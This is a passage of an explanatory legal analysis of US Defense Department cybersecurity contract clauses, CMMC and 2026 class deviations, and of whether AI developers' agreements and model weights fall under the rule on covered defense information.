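# US Defense Department Cybersecurity Clauses and CMMC: What They Require of AI Developers and Whether They Cover Model Weights

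## How the Defense Department imposes cybersecurity rules on its suppliers

The US Defense Department sets cybersecurity rules for its suppliers mainly through the contracts they sign. A good deal of sensitive but unclassified military information sits on the computers of private companies. A company that takes a defense contract usually promises to put certain security controls on those computers and to tell the department about certain break-ins. More recently, many contracts have also required the company to show that the controls exist. Developers of artificial intelligence now sell to the department as well, so the same promises can bind them. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and its recent documents carry that name.)

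Contracts matter more for AI developers than for banks or electric utilities, whose regulators have their own security rules. Congress has passed no general statute that sets security standards for AI developers' computer systems. However powerful its models are, a developer has duties to the department under the rules described here only if it signs a defense contract or subcontract, and the clauses in that agreement determine what those duties are. The developer owes them only to the department, which wrote them to protect its own information.

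### Clauses and the officials who insert them

Federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is chapter 1 of title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Department's additions, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), are in chapter 2. Both are primarily instructions to the government's own buyers. They apply to a company when a contracting officer, the official authorized to sign and change contracts for the government, puts a standard clause in the company's contract.

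In rough outline, the process starts when an office that needs something (the "requiring activity") describes what it wants. The contracting officer publishes a solicitation containing the clauses that the regulations prescribe for that kind of purchase, and companies bid knowing what those clauses are. Once the winner signs, the clauses become terms of the contract, and ignoring them is a breach.

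The most important clause here is DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), or "the safeguarding clause" for short. In its number, 252 is the part of the DFARS that contains the texts of clauses, like Part 52 in the FAR. The 204 refers to the part of the regulation that originally told contracting officers when to use the clause, and 7012 is a serial number.

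Amending these regulations normally means publishing a proposal, collecting comments and issuing a final rule, which can take years. A class deviation, which orders contracting officers across the department to depart from the printed rules for a whole class of contracts, is much quicker. The department used one for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that checks whether contractors meet the required controls. CMMC entered the DFARS through an interim rule in 2020, which the Biden administration put on hold, but the text still contained a compliance date of 1 October 2025. *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020* (Friedman, 2025) reported that, as the date approached, the department ordered its contracting officers to stop using the CMMC clause in new solicitations and contracts, though the clause remained in the DFARS.

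### The printed rules and the working rules in 2026

In 2026 the department did something similar on a far larger scale. A 2025 presidential order had called for cutting the FAR down to what is required by statute or needed for sound purchasing, and the resulting rewrite is called the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul". On 18 December 2025 the department issued deviations covering more than half the parts of the DFARS, effective 1 February 2026, according to MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, a post by lawyers at Miles & Stockbridge. One of them contained a new Part 240, on information security and supply chain security, which now holds the main cybersecurity rules for contractors.

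The printed regulation did not change, and the Department of War's public list of these orders, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, still describes the text in chapter 2 of title 48 as the official version. Contracting officers, however, work from a revised text. In the code, the safeguarding clause still carries a note that section 204.7304 governs its use, but contracting officers have stopped using that section. Its contents moved, with minor changes, to section 240.370 of the revised text, and the CMMC rules moved from subpart 204.75 to section 240.371.

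The working text also changes quickly. The department revised the Part 240 deviation on 29 June 2026, again in July and again on 3 September. The July version, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), combined new instructions about CMMC with a response to an unrelated court order about the Chinese company Alibaba. By its terms, the deviation lasts until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. The Miles & Stockbridge lawyers expect the formal rulemaking to take a few years.

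The clause numbers moved less than the rules around them:

| Subject | Number in the printed code | Number contracting officers now use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguarding of contractor systems | FAR 52.204-21 | FAR 52.240-93 |
| The safeguarding clause | DFARS 252.204-7012 | unchanged |
| Notice of NIST SP 800-171 assessment requirements | DFARS 252.204-7019 | deleted |
| NIST SP 800-171 assessments by the department | DFARS 252.204-7020 | DFARS 252.240-7997 |
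| Compliance with CMMC levels | DFARS 252.204-7021 | unchanged |
| Notice of CMMC levels | DFARS 252.204-7025 | unchanged |
| Rights in technical data (source of a definition in the safeguarding clause) | DFARS 252.227-7013 | DFARS 252.227-7989 |

Most of these changes are administrative. *The End of SPRS Scores Sort Of*, a podcast by the compliance company Summit 7, says the FAR clause in the first row has a new number but keeps the same title and 15 requirements and applies to the same information.

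The deletion of 252.204-7019 is more substantive. That provision required a bidder subject to NIST SP 800-171, the federal list of security requirements for this kind of information, to have a current assessment of its relevant systems, and it explained how to post a self-assessment score in a department database. MSLaw explains that CMMC alone now covers these requirements. But until November 2028, a contracting officer includes the CMMC clause only if the office requesting the purchase decides that the contractor needs a particular CMMC level. Otherwise, the contract can apparently require the security controls without any routine check that the contractor meets them, although the department keeps the right to send its own assessors.

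None of these memos binds a company directly. The July revision is addressed to military commanders and procurement chiefs, and it affects suppliers only through the agreements those officials' staff write. For agreements already in force, it directed contracting officers to modify each contract to remove the suspended CMMC requirements, either before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. Old and new clause numbers will therefore coexist for some time. To learn its duties, a developer has to check the clauses in its own contract, and their dates, before turning to the regulations.

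### What the clauses protect and what they demand

Three categories of unclassified information determine which duties apply. Classified information comes under a separate system, the National Industrial Security Program. The working definitions below follow the Department of War's July revision.

- Federal contract information (FCI) is information, not meant for public release, that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service.
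- Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.
- Covered defense information is the category in the safeguarding clause: roughly, CUI and military or space-related technical information with a link to the performance of a defense contract.

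FCI is the broadest of these categories and gets the lightest protection, the 15 basic requirements in the FAR clause. CUI and covered defense information carry heavier duties. How the rules apply to AI models depends almost entirely on the exact definition of covered defense information, which is much more complicated than the one-line version.

The duties themselves are quick to state. Under the safeguarding clause, a contractor must apply NIST SP 800-171 to its own systems that hold covered defense information; the department enforces Revision 2 of that list, which has 110 requirements. The same clause obliges the contractor to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. CMMC adds an assessment, by the company itself or by someone outside it, of whether the required controls are in place. (Cloud services that a company runs for the department follow a different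 clause, which the printed code numbers 252.239-7010. The department has replaced the surrounding Part 239 by class deviation too.)

These duties arrived over about a decade, and the last of them is still unsettled:

- **31 December 2017:** the safeguarding clause's deadline for contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171.
- **October 2024:** the department finalises the rule that sets up the CMMC programme, as Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* recounts.
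- **November 2025:** the final rule on CMMC contract clauses takes effect, with self-assessments as the first phase.
- **18 December 2025:** the department issues the new Part 240 by class deviation. In the same month Congress orders a security framework for AI.
- **1 February 2026:** contracting officers begin working from the new Part 240.
- **13 July 2026:** the department suspends CMMC's second phase, due on 10 November, which would have brought in assessments by outside firms.
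- **3 September 2026:** a further revision of the deviation keeps the suspension in contracting officers' instructions. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to reverse.
- **December 2026:** the suspension stands, and so do the safeguarding clause and the self-assessments. In late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), the department's CMMC task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme.

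### Model weights, and why a state would want them

An AI model that writes text or code is stored as files of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single external drive.

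A foreign government that stole a copy of the weights would benefit from the developer's spending on chips, data, researchers and failed experiments. It could run the model on its own machines, where the developer could not monitor its use or cut off its access, and train the model further to remove the refusals that the developer built in. If US forces use the same model or a closely related one, the government could also take as long as it liked to search for inputs that make that model fail. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of advanced hardware, and a stolen model falls behind as its developer releases better ones. Even so, a few months' use of a leading model could be very valuable to an intelligence service.

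Weights exist in different places at different stages of a model's life, and the differences matter legally.

Developers train a general-purpose model for weeks or months on thousands of chips, mostly using data they have gathered or bought for themselves. They usually do this before any particular defense contract and independently of it, so the government may have contributed nothing to the resulting weights.

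Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of data. A military customer might supply maintenance records or intelligence reports, for example. Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights (or sometimes a small file of adjustments to the first) that is close to the original but shaped by the customer's data.

Serving a model means running it to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but the operator loads copies of them into the memory of every group of machines that runs the model, and users' questions and the model's answers pass through the same machines. These machines may belong to the developer, a cloud company or the department.

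The clauses apply to particular information and to the systems that hold it. Two identical copies of a model may therefore have different legal protection if one is in a research cluster that has never held a government file and the other is on a server that handles sensitive military questions.

Would any of the department's cybersecurity rules apply if a foreign intelligence service broke into a developer that holds a defense contract and copied the weights of its best model, without accessing any files the department supplied?

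## Which agreements with AI developers carry the clauses

Whether the clauses apply to an AI developer depends first on the type of agreement it signed. The department's best-known agreements with AI developers are of a type that no regulation automatically requires to include the safeguarding clause.

Models reach the department by several routes. This is the position for each under the text that contracting officers use in 2026:

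| Route | The safeguarding clause | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Automatic | If the buying office asks for a level |
| Purchase of commercial products or services | Automatic | If the buying office asks for a level |
| Purchase solely of off-the-shelf items | Exempt | Exempt |
| Other transaction agreement | By negotiation | By negotiation |
| Subcontract | If the contract above has it and the work involves covered defense information | If the contract above requires it and the subcontractor's systems will handle FCI or CUI |
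| Sale through a reseller or cloud company | Goes into the seller's contract; reaches the developer only as a subcontractor | Same |

"Automatic" means that the regulations require the contracting officer to include the clause. If the officer forgets, the clause may still bind the company. In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States*, a 1963 case, a federal court treated a mandatory clause as part of a procurement contract that lacked it, and later courts have done the same for clauses that carry out an important procurement policy. But a company can sign the safeguarding clause and have very little to do, because the security duties apply to systems that hold covered defense information, and some developers' systems may hold none.

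### Ordinary and commercial purchases

The government normally buys goods or services for its own use through procurement contracts. Under the Department of War's July revision, contracting officers must put the safeguarding clause in all such contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf items.

Part 12 of the FAR exempts sellers of commercial products and services from many of the usual government terms, but not from this clause, because the instruction expressly includes Part 12 purchases. So if a defense office buys a year's access to a commercial model, plus some work to connect it to the office's databases, the clause belongs in the contract. The CMMC instruction has the same scope, and from 10 November 2028 it will require the CMMC clause if the contractor has to use its own systems to handle FCI or CUI.

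Some purchases go through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that any agency can order from. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. A later GSA offer replaced the $1 price with discounted charges based on use. Because the standing contract is GSA's, a defense office would normally add the safeguarding clause through the order it places. The CMMC instruction explicitly mentions task and delivery orders. The instruction for the safeguarding clause mentions only "solicitations and contracts", but the FAR defines "contract" broadly enough to include many orders.

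### Is a model an off-the-shelf item?

The exemption could matter a great deal to AI developers, since most of them sell the same models to all their customers. Whether they can use it depends on how section 2.101 of the FAR defines a commercially available off-the-shelf item. It must be an item of supply that is a commercial product and sells in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace, and the seller must offer it to the government without modification, in the form in which it sells commercially.

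The first difficulty is whether access to an AI model counts as an "item of supply". A copy of a program that the department installs on its own machines fits that term fairly well, but the leading developers rarely sell their best models that way. They sell access to a model that stays on their own or a cloud company's servers, which looks like a service. The FAR defines commercial products and commercial services separately, and its off-the-shelf definition refers only to products. The department's safeguarding clause also uses the term "cloud computing services", which supports treating such access as a service.

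The service reading fits the text better, and a developer that relied on the exemption for a hosted model would be taking a risk. A seller could argue that a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription is a licence for a software product with a fixed name and a price per user, wherever the servers are. That argument has some merit, because agencies have bought software licences as products for decades and nobody wrote the definition with hosted models in mind.

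An off-the-shelf item must also be unmodified. When Anthropic announced its 2025 award, it mentioned its "Claude Gov" models alongside an accredited version of its ordinary business product. A model that a developer trains for government customers and sells to nobody else fails this requirement, though it might still be a commercial product, because that definition allows minor modifications. The same applies to the military-tuned models that Vincent (2026) reported were in early deployment, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A model with exactly the commercial weights, running on servers reserved for government users, is a harder case, because the product the department is paying for is arguably modified even though the weights are not.

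Finally, the contract must be solely for off-the-shelf items. If it also includes fine-tuning, or engineers who help staff use the model, the exemption does not cover any of the contract.

That leaves a narrow set of agreements without the clauses, most likely purchases of standard software or subscriptions with nothing added. Under such a purchase, an employee could paste a sensitive document into a commercial service whose operator never agreed to the safeguarding clause. The department would then be relying on its separate rules about which cloud services may hold such documents.

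### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a legal instrument that is not a procurement contract, grant, or cooperative agreement. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets the department use one for a prototype project. The FAR and DFARS govern procurement contracts, so their clauses are part of such an agreement only if both sides agree to include them. The July revision is consistent with this, since its section on the safeguarding clause applies to "contracts and subcontracts", and neither that section nor the one on CMMC mentions other transactions.

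Congress wanted the department to be able to work with companies that avoid defense contracting because of its paperwork. One common way for a project to qualify is to include a "nontraditional" contractor in a significant role. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently done defense work under the government's full cost accounting standards, which describes most AI developers.

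The department's negotiators can ask for the safeguarding clause, or for terms copied from it. They have a reason to do so if they plan to share CUI, because the government-wide CUI regulation directs agencies to seek, where feasible, a written agreement on protecting CUI before sharing it with outsiders. But the company can bargain over the wording, and it has considerable leverage if the department badly wants its model.

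Whether the clause applies can change when the prototype is finished. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded, the statute allows a follow-on production award without a new competition. The clause is included automatically if the department writes that award as a procurement contract, but the parties negotiate again if the award is a new other transaction.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

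On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four are other transaction agreements, which do not automatically include the safeguarding clause, although the release (CDAO, 2025) called them "contract awards" and most news coverage has called them contracts. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three of them and describes each as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". OpenAI's award came a month earlier, and HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, reproduces a June notice with the same description.

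The notices also name the companies that signed, including Google Public Sector LLC and OpenAI Public Sector LLC, subsidiaries set up for government business. Two of the three July notices cover Anthropic and Google. The third names AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, and does not mention xAI, but by elimination it must be xAI's award. Which company signed could matter if a model is stolen, because a cybersecurity clause binds the company that signs it, and the cluster that holds the parent's best model may belong to a different company in the group.

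The department obligated only $1,999,998 to each company at the time of award, about one per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov's record for OpenAI, last modified in March 2026, still showed a total of about $2 million.

The award notices and the CDAO release do not mention any security terms. More of the agreements' text became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The article does not mention a cybersecurity clause for the companies' own systems, but one could be in the redacted text. It remains unconfirmed whether any of the four agreements includes the safeguarding clause or something like it.

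The pages show that all four agreements contain an information-sharing provision, under which the department may give the developer test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. At least some of that material is probably CUI, which such a clause would cover.

Even the released text is not entirely reliable. The files include a version of OpenAI amendment P00003 that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this was a draft it had rejected and that the executed agreement does not contain the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that hours later. The dispute did not concern cybersecurity, but it is a reason not to assume that any one released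 page is from the agreement in force.

### The agreements in force in December 2026

In early 2026 the department tried to extend the prototype agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the administration had responded by cancelling the company's government deals and designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that barred defense contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. According to The Intercept, a federal judge overturned the designation in August. The ruling would not necessarily revive a cancelled agreement, and Vincent reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models.

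The other three developers signed. OpenAI's terms appear in an amendment dated 27 February, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) also describes them as changes to the 2025 deal, so the legal form of OpenAI's agreement seems to have stayed the same. The contract language OpenAI published includes limits on surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions a similar deal for xAI's chatbot, Grok. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deployments.

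On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI). SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) described these as procurement contracts. If that is correct, they should contain the safeguarding clause. But SiliconANGLE also called OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement a "one-year contract", so its wording is weak evidence of an agreement's legal form.

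HigherGov also lists a smaller other transaction agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, worth up to $3.5 million, for "AI platform training" beginning in October 2025. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that it was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government, larger than anything the department had paid by then under the $200 million ceiling.

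| Agreement | Legal form | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prototype, June 2025 | Other transaction | Runs to 15 June 2027, after an extension |
| Google prototype, July 2025 | Other transaction | Recorded as two years, so to July 2027 |
| xAI prototype (AIQ Phase LLC), July 2025 | Other transaction | Recorded as two years, so to July 2027 |
| Anthropic prototype, July 2025 | Other transaction | Reported cancelled, March 2026 |
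| OpenAI and Cyber Command, October 2025 | Other transaction | Due to end 15 October 2026; no extension confirmed |
| OpenAI, classified networks, February 2026 | Amendment to the prototype agreement | Apparently in force |
| Google and xAI, classified networks, 2026 | Not confirmed | Apparently in force |
| Seven companies, May 2026 | Described in the press as procurement contracts | Apparently in force |

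The end dates of the Google and xAI agreements are uncertain. The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but HigherGov's entries for the Google and AIQ Phase agreements list a duration of two years, and Anthropic described its own agreement as lasting two years. The July date is most likely a one-year estimate for the first piece of work within a longer agreement, but none of these records confirms this. The department was still using the companies' models on 31 August, when it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI site, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

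Even if the agreement for a classified deployment contains the safeguarding clause, neither the clause nor CMMC covers a copy of the model on a classified network, because both apply only to unclassified contractor systems. The clause could still apply to the developer's ordinary office and research computers, but only if they hold covered defense information.

### A reporting rule for every kind of agreement

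Section 236.4 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is separate from the purchasing rules, is written to cover other transactions. In the July 2026 wording of eCFR's *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, the duty to report cyber incidents "shall be included in all forms of agreements" between the government and a contractor where covered defense information is on, or passes through, the contractor's covered systems. The section lists other transaction agreements by name. It also covers agreements for "operationally critical support", meaning transport and logistics that the military needs in a contingency, which few AI developers provide. The department last amended the section in March 2024, in a change concerning the account that a company needs to file a report (Federal Register, 2024).

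So if the department gives OpenAI or Google covered defense information under a prototype agreement, and the company keeps it on its own unclassified system, the agreement is supposed to contain the reporting duty. It does not have to contain the security controls in NIST SP 800-171, because section 236.4, which covers incidents and their aftermath, does not require them, so a developer could have to report a break-in to a system it had not agreed to secure.

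Suppose the agreement leaves the duty out. Does the regulation bind the company anyway?

There is a decent case that the duty to investigate and report incidents exists even without the contract term, which would then serve only as a reminder. Paragraph (b) is addressed to the company and says that "the contractor shall" investigate and report when it discovers an incident of the relevant kind. When the department finalised the rule, Federal Register (2016) described it as implementing reporting duties that Congress had imposed by statute, and stated that mandatory reporting "applies to all forms of agreements".

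The section's structure, however, suggests that the regulation does not bind every company directly. Paragraph (a) requires agreements to include the duty, word for word or by reference, which would be largely pointless if the regulation already bound every company. It also says that the agreement prevails over the regulation if they conflict, as long as the law allowed the conflicting term. The 2015 preamble, available from GPO, the government's printer, likewise says that all relevant agreements "are required to include" the reporting terms. Practising lawyers seem to have read it this way at the time. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2016) told companies with other kinds of agreement to expect new terms implementing the rule, though it was unclear when.

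The second reading looks stronger. Paragraph (a) is an order to the people who write the agreements, and paragraph (b) supplies the content they must include. A company whose agreement lacks the term could not breach it, and section 236.4 sets no penalty of its own. The department could ask a court to read the missing term into the agreement, as in *Christian*, but that doctrine developed around procurement contracts, and extending it to an instrument that Congress designed to escape procurement law would be hard to justify. A sensible developer would report anyway, given how much it wants the department's business, but the department could not count on being able to compel it.

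### Developers that are only subcontractors

Many military users reach a model through another company's product. The July 2025 CDAO release mentions an Army workspace for language models powered by the company Ask Sage, and department data platforms, including Maven Smart System, that have AI models embedded in them. Cloud companies also provide access. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models was already approved for work at the highest classification level. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes a later partnership to sell OpenAI's models to government through Amazon Web Services.

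In these arrangements the intermediary holds the defense contract, and the developer takes on the duties only through flow-down, the requirement that a contractor copy a clause into its subcontracts. Paragraph (m) of *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* requires this for subcontracts for operationally critical support and those whose performance "will involve covered defense information". Subcontracts for commercial products and services are not exempt. The contractor may change only the names of the parties in the clause, so a developer cannot negotiate a softer version. A developer selling directly to the department might claim an exemption for off-the-shelf items, but paragraph (m), which covers sales to a contractor, does not mention such items.

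The intermediary must decide whether the information it sends a subcontractor is still covered defense information when it arrives, and consult the contracting officer if necessary. For AI, the answer depends largely on who runs the model.

A contractor might build a tool that analyses maintenance records, some of which are CUI. If the tool sends each record to the AI developer's servers for summarising, the developer receives covered defense information. The contractor must then pass the clause down to the developer or, if it treats the developer as an outside cloud provider, ensure that the developer meets the clause's cloud security baseline. A developer that refuses both should not receive the records.

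If a cloud company runs the same model on its own servers under a licence, and the developer cannot see what customers type, the department's records stay with the cloud company. The developer supplies the weights for a fee, and its own computers never handle the department's information. The same would be true of a reseller that only sells licences. Even if soldiers use the model every day, paragraph (m) does not seem to require flow-down to the developer in these cases.

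The reporting rule in part 236 has its own flow-down provision, which applies if the subcontract will involve a covered contractor information system. This test would usually give the same result as the one in the safeguarding clause. The provision matters most when the prime agreement is an other transaction without that clause. The contractor then has no clause to pass down, and the reporting duty is the only one of these obligations that the regulations still direct it to pass on.

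All of this assumes that the information needing protection passes from the department to the developer. If model weights were covered defense information, a developer that supplied only a model would hold such information from the start.

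## Whether model weights count as covered defense information

If a developer trained a commercial model with its own money and data, the weights are probably not covered defense information, even when the department buys access to the model. Weights that the developer fine-tunes on the department's sensitive records probably are covered, and the weights of a model built for a weapon system almost certainly are. These answers depend on how well older categories fit a file of numbers, because the definitions don't mention model weights and were written for engineering drawings, manuals and source code.

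### The definition, part by part

Under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, unclassified information has to meet three requirements:

1. It is controlled technical information, or other information described in the CUI Registry, the National Archives' public list of categories.
2. It "requires safeguarding or dissemination controls" under law, regulations and government-wide policies.
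3. It has a link to the contract. Either the department supplied it to support the work and marked it or identified it in the contract or order, or the contractor "collected, developed, received, transmitted, used, or stored" it in support of performing the contract.

The link to the contract is easy to show, because almost anything a company handles while doing the work is "used" or "stored" in support of the contract. The other two requirements therefore set most of the limits on the definition.

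The Registry has more than a hundred categories, and the one that matters most for weights is controlled technical information. The clause defines this as technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on who may access, use, copy or release it. The information would also have to qualify for one of the department's distribution statements B through F, which are labels that limit who may receive a technical document. Statement B, for example, restricts a document to US government agencies, while statement A allows public release. An office can restrict a document for several reasons, including export control and the protection of a company's proprietary information. The definition excludes information that is "lawfully publicly available without restrictions."

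The Registry cites the safeguarding clause itself as the legal authority for protecting controlled technical information. For that category, the condition that a law or regulation require protection therefore adds little, because the clause itself satisfies it.

The government-wide definition of CUI, in section 2002.4(h) of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers information created or held by or for the government that some rule requires or permits an agency to protect. The Department of War's June 2026 revision of Part 240 repeats this part of the definition. The government-wide definition excludes classified information. It also excludes information that an organisation outside the executive branch keeps in its own systems, if the information did not come from an agency and nobody created or held it for one.

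That exclusion describes a commercial developer's weights very well. The difficulty is that the safeguarding clause does not repeat it.

### Whether using a commercial model for the department makes it covered

Suppose a developer trained a general-purpose model before it had any defense customers, and now runs it to answer military users' questions under a contract with the safeguarding clause. The developer is using the weights in support of performing the contract. Is that use enough to make the weights covered defense information?

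A lawyer arguing for coverage would start by pointing out that the definition doesn't limit where information comes from if the contractor "used" it for the contract. The clause borrows the Registry's descriptions of categories but does not adopt the part 2002 definition or its exclusion, and it lists controlled technical information separately. A model that the department buys for planning or intelligence work has a military application. The developer tightly controls access to the weights, and proprietary information is an accepted reason for restricting a technical document. On this reading, the weights satisfy every element of the definition.

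The opposing argument is that the required controls have to come from the government. No law obliges a developer to keep its weights secret, so doing so is a business decision. Distribution statements are part of the department's system for managing technical documents that it produces, pays for or receives, and a commercial model that never leaves the developer's servers does not enter that system. The Registry is a list of kinds of CUI, so it would be strange for one of its descriptions to cover information that the governing regulation excludes from CUI. The revised Part 240 supports this reading, because it requires contractors to secure their systems "in accordance with 32 CFR 2002" as well as the clause.

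The department has also read "in support of the performance of the contract" more narrowly than its literal meaning. In early guidance to industry, it said the phrase was not meant to cover a contractor's internal information that is incidental to the contract, such as personnel or financial records. This helps the developer only a little, because the weights are hardly incidental when the department is buying access to the model.

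The practical consequences of the broad reading are the deciding argument against it. The clause goes into contracts for commercial products and services. If using proprietary technology to serve a military customer were enough, the source code of a commercial database or operating system would become covered defense information as soon as its maker used it to perform a defense contract. The maker would then have to apply all 110 requirements to the systems where its engineers write the code. A rule with that effect on the whole software industry would probably be worded much more clearly. Congress's decision in December 2025 to order a separate security framework for AI is weaker evidence against the broad reading.

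The narrow reading is therefore better, though the broad reading has some support. A contracting officer who wanted the base weights protected would be safest negotiating a term that expressly requires it. Labelling the weights as covered defense information in the contract might not be enough, because the labelling part of the definition applies to information the department provided to the contractor, and here the developer had the weights first.

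If a developer delivers its weights for installation on government machines, the department's copy can be CUI in the category for proprietary business information, because federal law forbids government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets. If the department marks that copy and passes it to a second company to install and maintain, the second company has received covered defense information. It could then have to meet the 110 requirements for those weights, even though the developer does not have to meet them for its own copy.

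### Software, technical data or a database

Controlled technical information must first be technical information, which the safeguarding clause defines as "technical data or computer software". For the meaning of those terms it refers to a clause about something else, the government's licence rights. In the printed code that clause is 252.227-7013, DFARS's *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), and its companion for software is 252.227-7014, DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025). The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* has combined the two subjects in a single clause, 252.227-7989, for contracting officers to use since 1 February 2026. The relevant definitions are these:

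| Term | Meaning | Fit with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Instructions, rules or routines in a form that can cause a computer to perform specific operations | Weak, since weights do nothing until a program reads them |
| Computer software | Programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would allow someone to recreate the software; excludes databases | Arguable |
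| Computer database | A collection of recorded data in a form a computer can process; excludes software | Literal |
| Technical data | Recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, in any form; excludes software and financial or management information | Good, if weights are not software |

A model in use consists of its weights and an ordinary program that loads them and carries out a long series of multiplications and additions with them. The program may be fairly short and much the same for many models. On this description, the program is the software and the weights are data that it processes. But models differ from one another almost entirely in their weights. Someone would also need the weights to recreate the model, which brings them close to the "formulae" and "related material" in the definition of software.

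Read literally, the definition of a database covers model weights, but it would also cover nearly any digital file, and people do not normally look up entries in a set of weights. The new Part 227 makes it harder to decide whether weights are a database, because its general list of definitions excludes databases from software without defining "database."

The security requirements do not depend on whether weights are software or technical data, because both are technical information. A database of technical material that is not software can be technical data. To keep its weights out of that category, a developer would have to argue that they are neither software nor recorded information of a technical nature, which is implausible. The safeguarding clause's examples of technical information include data sets, source code and executable code.

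The lawyers who have written about the classification mostly discuss licence rights. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, argues that the two categories fit weights with difficulty, "and sometimes not at all". It warns that the government might claim that a developer produced fine-tuned weights under the contract because government money paid for the fine-tuning, even though the underlying model was entirely commercial. It also warns that if a developer uses one base model for both commercial and government work, mixed funding could give the government much broader rights than the developer intended. It finds no clear regulatory answer on either point. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Law360), by lawyers at Steptoe, adds that the department can sometimes acquire rights in software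 that the contractor never delivered, so a developer needs records of when it wrote or changed each piece of code.

Licence rights and security duties are separate. The government can have a broad licence to use software that nobody has to protect, and CUI can include information that belongs entirely to a company. But the same facts bear on both, so a developer that accepts in a dispute over rights that it produced weights under a defense contract with the department's money will struggle to argue that it did not create them for the government.

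### Whether export controls change the answer

The Registry also has a category for export-controlled information. An export control on weights would strengthen the case for coverage, because federal regulation, not just the developer's own policy, would then impose the dissemination controls.

The Commerce Department created such a control in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to the export control list. Today's leading models very probably exceed that threshold. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and that its staff would not enforce it. A year later, the Bradley lawyers still described the rule as restricting foreign access to weights, but the announcement makes it unsafe to assume the rule is in effect. It is unconfirmed whether Commerce has formally removed these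 weights from the list or introduced another control on weights.

An enforced export control would considerably strengthen the argument for coverage, but it would not settle the question. A developer could still rely on the exclusion for a company's own information, since an export rule restricts who may receive the weights without making them the government's. A cautious developer would ask the contracting officer for a written answer.

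Military export controls are a more immediate concern for specialised models. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other defense articles, and related software and technical data. According to the National Law Review article, integrating an AI model into a defense article, or training it on controlled technical data, may bring the model under those rules.

### How weights can contain training data

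A model can sometimes reproduce long passages from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. This can happen even though the weights do not look like a copy of that data. The file contains billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular sentence in the training data.

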